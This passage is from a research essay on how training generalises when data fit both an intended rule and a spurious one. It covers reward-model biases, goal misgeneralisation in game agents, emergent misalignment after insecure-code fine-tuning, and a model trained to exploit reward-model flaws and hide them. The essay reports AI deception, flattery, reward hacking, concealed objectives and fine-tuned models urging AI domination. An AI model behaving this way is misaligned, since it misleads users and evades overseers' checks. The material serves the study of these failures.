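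A network's design and training method can partly make up for a lack of text in producing a preference for grammar. Teams in the BabyLM Challenge competed to train the best model on 10 million or 100 million words (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). The organisers used Warstadt's test set as one of their measures. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) reprints the official averages, on a scale where 100 would be a perfect preference for grammar. One entry scored 29.4 after 10 million words and another 58.0 after 100 million, although a third scored −9.7 after 10 million.

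Current models learn from trillions of words, so the trend supports the view that abstract goals will be easy to learn. However, grammar may be an unusually easy abstraction, because predicting text constantly requires it. Warstadt and colleagues dropped a task about whether a sentence contains two words of opposite meaning, because only the public model could learn it even without a competing cue. They expect models to need more data both to represent and to prefer higher-level features, such as whether one sentence implies another.

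### Predicting which feature wins

Lovering and colleagues began with a mistake made by BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa. After fine-tuning to predict whether one sentence implies another, BERT treats "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences contain the same words. In its fine-tuning data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap were labeled "implies". Yet a probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, so the model had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

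They proposed that two quantities predict whether a model will use the intended feature, which they call the target. One is the rate of counterexamples, meaning training examples that contain the cue but not the target. The other is relative extractability:

relative extractability = description length of the cue / description length of the target

Features that are easier to learn have shorter description lengths, so a ratio above 1 means the target is easier to learn than the cue.

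To vary this ratio widely, Lovering and colleagues trained a small recurrent network from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. Initially, half the sequences had both features and half had neither. The cue was always the presence of the number 2, and they compared four targets. The examples in the table are shortened.

| Target | Example | Cue, kilobits | Target, kilobits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
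| Contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| Starts with a repeated number | 5 5 11 12 2 | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.0024 |
| Repeats a number side by side | 11 12 3 3 2 | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.0015 |
| First and last numbers match | 7 2 11 12 7 | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.0009 |

They then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the sequences with counterexamples. When the target was the presence of a 1, replacing 0.1% of the sequences, or 200, eliminated all errors. When the target was about a thousand times harder to extract than the cue, the network kept making mistakes even when counterexamples made up a large part of its training data.

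With counterexamples, the networks eventually recognised the harder targets in sequences that also contained a 2, but not reliably in sequences without one. This generalisation is reasonable because training never included a target without the cue, so the rule "both features must be present" fit every example. Warstadt's tie-breakers avoid this problem because some have the grammatical feature without the cue and others the reverse. Similarly, if a developer rewards popular truths and penalises popular falsehoods, a model could learn to assert only what is both true and popular. To rule that out, the developer would also have to reward truths that few people believe.

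For their language tests, Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets in which the target was whether a sentence is grammatical. In one, every grammatical training sentence had a singular noun just before the verb, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". Counterexamples kept the singular noun but broke subject-verb agreement, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman". Each dataset began with 2,000 sentences. They recorded the lowest rate of counterexamples at which a fine-tuned model became almost perfect (an F-score above 0.99), then calculated the rank correlation between that rate and relative extractability. A correlation of −1 would mean that targets that were relatively easier to extract always needed fewer counterexamples.

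| Model | Relative extractability | Cue's description length alone | Target's description length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GloVe vectors with a recurrent network | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

How hard the target was to learn by itself was a poor predictor. For RoBERTa, the difficulty of learning the cue alone was about as good a predictor as the ratio. When the target was easier to learn than the cue, models tended to use the target even without counterexamples.

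These correlations support the hypothesis, but they come from only 20 datasets that share three grammatical rules. The correlation was weakest for GPT-2, the model in the table whose training on text is most like that of current chat models. Lovering and colleagues also say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Testing that would require changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning. Their language tests also did not include grammatical sentences without the cue, so the models may have learned to require both the cue and grammaticality.

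### Why a decodable concept can lose

A toy classifier with two inputs shows how a model can learn to rely little on a concept that a probe can decode perfectly. Suppose each activation contains a cue, which is 3 or −3, and a concept, which is 1 or −1. In the training data, both are positive for one label and negative for the other. The classifier computes w₁ × cue + w₂ × concept, and both weights start at zero.

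Every training example pushes the weights in the direction (3, 1), so the weights stay in the ratio 3 to 1. On the activation (−3, 1), where the cue and the concept disagree, weights of (3, 1) give a score of −9 + 1 = −8, so the classifier follows the cue. It would do so on every such activation, even though the second number alone identifies the concept without error.

If we add a few training examples in which the cue and the concept disagree, with labels that match the concept, the classifier gets them wrong at first. Each correction changes the weights in the direction (−3, 1), and the classifier gets these examples right once w₂ is more than three times w₁. If the cue were a thousand times as strong as the concept, w₂ would have to be more than a thousand times w₁. Real networks are more complicated, but this is one reason the ratio of cue strength to concept strength could matter more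 than whether the concept is decodable.

It also explains how the two studies fit together. Warstadt's check on single features tests whether a model can learn a feature when there is no competing one, whereas relative extractability compares how quickly it learns two competing features. A model pretrained on 1 million words can pass the check and still learn title case much sooner than irregular verbs. More pretraining may have narrowed that gap, but this is a conjecture because Warstadt and colleagues did not measure extractability.

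*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning updates to pretrained language models cannot separate the part of the training signal that makes a task learnable from a part that merely correlates with it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* extends the comparison to cues that predict the label less well than the intended feature. Its experiments on artificial and image data varied how well each feature predicted the label and how easy it was to extract. Networks could rely too heavily on the easier feature even when the harder one was more predictive.

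### Retraining only the last layer

If a network has learned both the cue and the concept, a developer may be able to make it use the concept instead of the cue without retraining the whole network. In the invented example, the developer trains new weights on data where the cue is positive and negative equally often for each label. The cue's weight then stays at zero, and the concept's weight grows.

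Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tried this on real networks in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In training, the background matched the bird 95% of the time. They took an image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs and fine-tuned it on this data. Then they replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer, using a small dataset with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background.

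The table shows each network's accuracy on the combination of label and cue that it classified worst. The networks for the last two datasets are versions of BERT.

| Task | Cue | Original last layer | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
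| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The retrained bird classifier's average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been a useful hint on most pictures. The gains were smaller on text than on images, although other methods designed to remove reliance on cues did not do much better on text.

In a more extreme test, the background matched the bird in every training picture. The network's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell to 38.4%, but when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as one trained on balanced data, but it gave more weight to the background.

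A network trained with a perfect cue may not recognise the concept as well. In another experiment, the top half of each training picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a harder image that always had the same label. The network relied entirely on the top half. Logistic regression on its activations could still distinguish the bottom images accurately if they were other digits or clothes, but not if they were cars and trucks. The result for cars and trucks agrees with Lovering and colleagues' warning that a feature may hide another that is much harder to extract.

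Retraining only the last layer does not always change what a network relies on most. Image networks tend to classify an object by its texture when texture and shape conflict. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised the share of these cases classified by shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

When the method works, it supports the optimist's view that attaching an output to an existing concept can take little new data. But the new layer succeeds because someone has identified the cue and collected examples where the cue fails. This is easy when the cue is a background, but much harder when the concept is truth and the cue is popular belief.

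### Misleading patterns in current language models

BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and they were fine-tuned to choose among a few labels. Chat models write whole answers, so they can combine a cue with the intended rule in many more ways.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on arithmetic, answering questions about a document, and following writing instructions. They planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one version, only the good answers contained an irrelevant date. They trained some models to imitate good answers, and others to make good answers more likely relative to bad ones.

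Raising the share from 10% to 90% often reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when the good answer to every affected question was "no answer", but in arithmetic it was often stable or slightly higher. On questions about documents, models that imitated good answers did better than those trained with the comparison methods, with about 40% to 48% correct in some settings against 30% to 34%. The comparison methods did better in arithmetic. Larger models may have been more robust, but the evidence was inconclusive.

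These results neither confirm nor refute the earlier pattern, because Shuieh and colleagues did not measure how extractable each feature was, and accuracy is an indirect sign of which rule a model learned. For example, a model that adds a needless date to a correct answer has learned the cue but loses no accuracy.

With a language model, a developer can break a tie between two rules by describing the task in words, which natural selection could not do. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) considers small datasets that fit both an intended rule and a misleading one. It proposes adding a written description of the task as a further training signal, to favour the intended rule. The developer can use the description to name a concept that the examples don't single out, provided that the model understands the description in the intended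 sense.

### What reward models learn from preferences

Reward models provide more evidence about current systems. Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses, one of which a person or another model preferred, and then use its scores as rewards when they fine-tune a chat model. The usual formula for the probability that response A is better than response B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

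where r is the reward model's score and σ turns the difference into a probability. The reward model is therefore a classifier of pairs, and it can learn any feature that preferred responses tend to share. If it learns a cue, the chat model earns rewards for producing that cue.

Preference data contain many such features. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the six parts of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, for cues without specifying them in advance. In one part, nine of the ten strongest features involved something other than particular words, mainly length and formatting. In another, none of the 95 candidates was significant, though the search could have missed cues it could not describe.

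Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how reward models respond to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. They compared the choices of four reward models, and of three commercial chat models acting as judges, with the majority choice of three people. On average, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of the pairs. On these pairs, the features had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's preferences but −0.12 with people's.

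Some of these cues predicted preferences only weakly in the training data for the four reward models. When only one of two responses used jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the rewritten jargon pairs. We would expect this if jargon is easy to extract, even though it predicts preferences only weakly. But Bharadwaj and colleagues did not measure how easy it is to extract, and in ordinary responses jargon may accompany other qualities that people like.

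Tests of whether reward models favour agreement with the user are closer to the BERT tests, because researchers can check whether the reward model can identify the right answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, selected questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and counted how often the reward model favoured agreeing with it.

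| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Ideally the first figure would be 0% and the second 100%. Every reward model sometimes stopped preferring an answer it had ranked first, so being able to identify the correct answer did not ensure that correctness determined the reward. The two Skywork-Qwen models share a training pipeline but started from pretrained models of different sizes. The one built on the larger model agreed with wrong suggestions a little over half as often as the other. This resembles Warstadt's finding that better pretraining leads models to generalise by the more abstract feature. But the comparison involves only two models, and they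 were tested on different sets of questions because each was tested on those it could answer.

Fein and colleagues also tried ablating the direction for each bias from the reward model's final activations. This reduced biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty, with little change in average accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not work for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. They conclude that the direction for agreement overlaps with information the reward model needs.

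### Removing the preference for long answers

When developers try to remove a reward model's bias toward a surface cue such as length, the model can end up with the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, matching a wrong solution first with a correct one of similar length and then with a correct one more than twice as long. The older DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the first pair but usually chose the correct solution in the second, evidently because it was longer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this bias, were less likely to choose the correct solution when it was the longer one.

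An experiment in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) produced a similar reversal by weighting training pairs according to length. It used RM-Bench, which varies the style of responses separately from their content. The better response has the more elaborate style in the benchmark's Easy comparisons and the plainer style in its Hard ones. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models do little better than chance on the Hard comparisons.

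| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Reweighted by length | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |
| Reweighted by the paper's own method | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |

When trained on ordinary data, the reward model favored elaborate responses and did worse than chance when style and content conflicted. Reweighting the data by length reversed this bias, so the model did worse than chance when style and content agreed, and it became no better at judging content. This was a single run, and the paper's own method reduced the bias without reversing it.

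A correction can also shift a model's reliance to a different cue. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

new reward = r − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Fine-tuning with λ at 0 did not change the model's expressed confidence or its accuracy. With λ at 4 or 8, its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Lamparth and colleagues infer that the penalty redirected training towards confidence, which the reward model also rewards. Part of the increase in confidence could also come from the shorter length itself, which leaves less room for doubts and qualifications.

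Ordinary tests of a reward model would miss this kind of substitution. A developer can estimate how much the score rises with length on a fixed set of responses, subtract that, and find no remaining effect of length on the same set. But fine-tuning makes the chat model write different responses, whose features may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if it includes the true quality of every response. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none was reported with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend fine-tuning with the corrected reward, or using it to select among many responses, and then checking length, confidence, flattery and correctness together.

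## What trained agents and assistants pursued when their training left the goal ambiguous

The fourth claim in the optimistic reply, that training attaches a goal to a concept, is about systems that act. Image classifiers and reward models can rely on the wrong feature, but they only label or score things. Researchers test the claim much as they test classifiers, by training a system where two goals earn the same reward and then observing it where the goals call for different actions. They have done this with game-playing agents trained from random weights and, more loosely, with pretrained language models.

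### Agents that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to reward. The network saw only pixels, and the only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

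When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, often just because the coin was in its way. A policy that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down got it in 55.50%.

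The network had two outputs, an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing a coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned from the same rewards to assign high value to the wall.

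Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the error, even though an agent that ignored the coin would lose little reward. If it still ran into half of the moved coins, it would average 9.9 points per level, against 10 for an agent that always got the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere. But a small amount of variety isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

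*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a different training objective for cases where such levels are rare. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score on that level minus the agent's score. In the calculation above, the average regret is 0.1 points, but the regret on a level where the agent misses the coin is 10 points. Training that minimises the largest regret therefore has to improve the agent's performance on the rare levels. In theory, the resulting agent is guaranteed to be robust if training works perfectly. In experiments, this method made agents more robust than ordinary training did, though some still pursued the proxy.

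### Collecting keys for their own sake

Langosco and colleagues' "Keys and Chests" game is closer to the story about food and reproduction. The agent moves through a maze, picking up keys and opening chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only this earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that looked for keys and opened chests along the way did well.

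The test had twice as many keys as chests. The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and collecting the extra ones delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had.

Langosco and colleagues compare such proxies to human concerns with food and love. They expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended objective when the proxy uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. Their agents resemble the products of evolution more than a language model does, because they had no concept of a coin or a chest before training. The same rewards had to teach them both to recognise these objects and to pursue them. The results support the argument from evolution for learners that start without the relevant concept,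 but they don't test the optimistic reply, which is about learners that already have it. A closer test of that reply would train a network to recognise coins before rewarding it for reaching them.

### A city that the training data never named

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, show how much a model's existing concepts can change what it learns from new examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". One of the five had the coordinates of Paris. They used 5,045 examples for each place, all involving known cities at least 2,000 km away, and none gave the place's real name.

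When asked which city such a name stood for, the fine-tuned models were right 56% of the time. They also assigned an average probability of 57% to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. These questions included no training examples, so the models must have stored something about the places during fine-tuning. When Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it, the model essentially failed.

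A network could fit this training data by memorising the distance from City 50337 to every known city, but that would take several bits per distance. Picking out one of 1,000 well-known cities takes only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), and a model that has already learned geography can then compute the distances. "City 50337 is Paris" is therefore a short explanation of the data for a pretrained network, though not for one with random weights, even though no single example states it.

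The inference was unreliable. The models predicted distances less accurately for known cities less than 2,000 km from the hidden place, probably because they had trouble producing distances shorter than any in training. In a harder task, where each example came from one of two unnamed arithmetic functions, the models were poor at identifying the pair, though better than chance. The models also had to infer only a fact, that the place was Paris, and the training didn't reward any outcome involving Paris.

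### From insecure code to harmful advice

According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't warn the user. On unrelated questions, the fine-tuned models sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or behaved deceptively. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and it is the best-known case of fine-tuning changing a language model's behaviour far beyond the training examples.

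How often models gave misaligned answers depended on the model, the training data and the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing which gave interesting answers, and that the rate of misaligned answers was much lower on 48 questions they had registered in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reproduced the Qwen result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* replaced the code in the training data with bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports.

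| Model | Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, eight selected questions | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4o, 48 pre-registered questions | Insecure code | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, original result | Insecure code | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reproduction | Insecure code | 6.6% |
| Qwen 32B | Bad advice | 18–39% |

The figure from the reproduction counts only coherent answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.3% to 10.1%. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the model trained on insecure code also answered incoherently 33% of the time, while the models trained on bad advice did so less than 1% of the time.

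In their most informative control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. A model fine-tuned on these examples did not become misaligned. It learned to write insecure code just as the original model did, so the code itself can't explain why only the original became misaligned. The new request changed what the code implied about the assistant, which was now helping a teacher instead of harming an unsuspecting user.

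Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes a similar result for cheating. A model that learned to cheat in training later expressed a desire for world domination, but this did not happen when the instructions had explicitly asked it to cheat. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

These models therefore generalised from an abstract property of the examples, roughly "this assistant means harm", whereas the game-playing agents had followed a direction of movement. Nobody had intended either outcome. The coding examples fitted "write insecure code when asked for code" just as well, and most people would have expected a model to learn only that. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict the broader result in a pre-registered survey.

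### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the concept that the fine-tuning had picked up. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any one area made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training responded similarly, so the effect doesn't depend on weakening a learned habit of refusing.

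To compare activations before and after fine-tuning, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, recorded on part of its pretraining text. They selected the 1,000 of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features whose activity on the test questions had risen most after fine-tuning, then steered the model with each one. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly.

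The strongest direction was one that Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from misaligned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. Wang and colleagues limited the steering so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, which makes it less likely that the steering simply broke the model.

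Several of the other features were about sarcasm, including one that was most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Different training data made different features more active, so the examples had not selected one fixed idea of evil. Models trained on obviously wrong answers had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control.

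Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many characters from its pretraining text. If fine-tuning strengthens a character who gives bad advice, the bad advice in the examples becomes more probable and the training loss falls, but the character's other behaviors also become more probable.

Wang and colleagues also found misalignment when they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A grader rewarded incorrect answers, so the model learned from a single number per answer instead of the full text of an example. They infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its written reasoning. After training, it sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

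The change was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 insecure examples and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. After the same number of steps on correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned. However, the model retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had reduced the broad misalignment more than the habit of writing insecure code.

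Later work mostly supports the idea that these directions exist before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This worked even with activations taken after pretraining alone. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features for sarcasm, deception and jailbreak characters in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or return a misaligned model nearly to normal.

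Vetter and colleagues also asked whether naturally occurring human text could cause emergent misalignment. They concluded that the meaning of the text was not enough to cause it, and that the structure of the responses or the phrasing typical of model-written text also mattered. The concept "harmful character" may therefore be easy to learn from some examples but not from others that express it equally well.

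### Why the broad change can be easier than the narrow one

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that models trained on bad medical advice can learn a rule limited to medicine, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient.

A commenter on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a forum version of this work, suggests why. A change of personality applies to every input, whereas a conditional rule requires the model to connect its behaviour to some feature of the input. In terms of steering, the two solutions replace an activation h with

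h + v (general)

h + g(x)v (narrow)

where v is the direction for harmful advice and g(x) is 1 if the input x is about medicine and 0 otherwise. Both fit training data that consist entirely of medical questions. The general solution only has to find v, while the narrow one must also learn g, and nothing in the data rewards it for doing so.

This fits how little of the model has to change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect appears even when researchers train only a single rank-1 adapter, which changes one weight matrix W to W + baᵀ. For an input h, the matrix's output changes by (a·h)b, which always lies along the direction b. Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules to see whether training could reach a less harmful solution, but found no strong example of a run that fitted the training data at least as well and stayed better aligned on other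 questions.

In classification, models often preferred the easier surface cue to the abstract rule. Here the abstract change is easier to learn, because the narrow alternative needs an extra condition. Ease of learning may explain both results. Sara Hooker, who leads the research group Cohere Labs, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the work shows "you can very effectively steer a model toward whatever objective you want". The work does show that a small dataset can redirect a model's behaviour, but the people who first wrote such a dataset did not get the behaviour they expected.

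### Replications and disputes in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether the insecure-code result holds across models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on either secure or insecure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat to use a gun after training on insecure code.

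The effect replicated in GPT-4o. The table shows how many points lower the open models scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, in two runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Parameters | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
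| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two models were significantly worse in both runs, and the table leaves out seven models that Schreiber and Goldstein classify as showing no effect. Larger models tended to show a larger effect (r = 0.67). That correlation depends on the few models above 200 billion parameters, but if it holds, better-pretrained models generalise more readily from insecure code to a harmful character. This would resemble RoBERTa's preference for grammatical rules, which grew with better pretraining.

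Insecure code seems to be a weak trigger for misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models they tested became misaligned on the same benchmark. They caution that bad medical advice is already close to the benchmark's questions about harm. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post, similarly argues that some answers are too similar to the training data to count as emergent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore measures eight kinds of behaviour separately and compares each fine-tuned model with a matched one trained on harmless data.

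Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code to overtraining. They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last one that wasn't significantly misaligned. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the task. They couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but reducing its learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

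The late appearance is hard to reconcile with the claim that the general solution is easier to learn. The broad change may begin before a benchmark can detect it. When Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active with only 5% incorrect answers, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. One of Schreiber and Goldstein's results is also consistent with this. Under adversarial prompts, the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, although the early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 was no worse than its counterpart trained on secure code.

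*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three other methods of prevention reduced the misalignment but left some that appeared only when the prompt contained certain triggers, some of them harmless.

As an alternative to the persona explanation, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct, instead of switching it from one character to another. To test this, it proposes fine-tuning on harmful data while training the model to keep answering questionnaires as each character did before. If the assistant still becomes harmful, the model can switch characters without losing the ability to keep them distinct.

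### Exploiting flaws that no example demonstrated

Emergent misalignment was unintended, but in 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a model an unwanted objective so that other researchers could practise finding it. Anthropic has since repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B. Training began with invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models. *Diff Mining* (2026) explains that the flaws were false beliefs about what reward models prefer, for example that they favour recipes containing chocolate or that they give higher scores to Spanish answers that mention a colour.

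The model was later trained to exploit some of these flaws, while others, including the one about colours in Spanish, were held back for testing. It also exploited flaws from the held-back group. Anthropic's replication reports similar tests and concludes that the model has internalised its objective.

The documents describe both chocolate in recipes and colours in Spanish as things reward models prefer, and no rule about the wording of answers covers both. The training therefore seems to have attached the behaviour to an abstract concept, "what reward models prefer", which the model could then apply to facts it had seen only in the documents. As with City 50337, the model combined information from separate parts of its training, although no training example combined it.

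The objective was also hard to hide completely. Further training taught the model to conceal these biases, and Anthropic says attempts to expose its replica through conversation alone failed. *Diff Mining*, which compares a model's scores for possible next words before and after fine-tuning, still found words related to at least a third of the 52 biases in the Llama version. The top results included "AI", which reflects the theme that all the biases share.

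This is good evidence that training can attach behaviour to an abstract concept, but the researchers made it easy by writing documents that stated the concept repeatedly, then supplying many varied examples of acting on it. A developer who wants a model to pursue what is good for people, however, can't write down in advance what that is in every case.

### Goals, roles or habits

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to decide whether behaviour is directed at a goal. They compare two explanations of a sequence of actions τ. The "agent" explanation says that the system is pursuing some reward R, and the "device" explanation says that it is following some fixed rule d:

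p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the probability given to each reward or rule before seeing the actions. If the agent and device explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agent / (p_agent + p_device). In a small grid world, a policy that always went to the goal's old position scored 0.9999, while a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere scored 0.067. A policy can therefore score highly as an agent even when it pursues the wrong goal. But the formula requires a list of possible rewards, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in complex settings.

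By this standard the maze agents pursued a goal. Reaching the top right corner of a new maze takes detours, so always moving up and right would fail. The CoinRun agent is more doubtful because "keep moving right" could be a habit rather than an outcome it promotes. *CoinRun* describes the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, which a habit would explain as well as a goal would.

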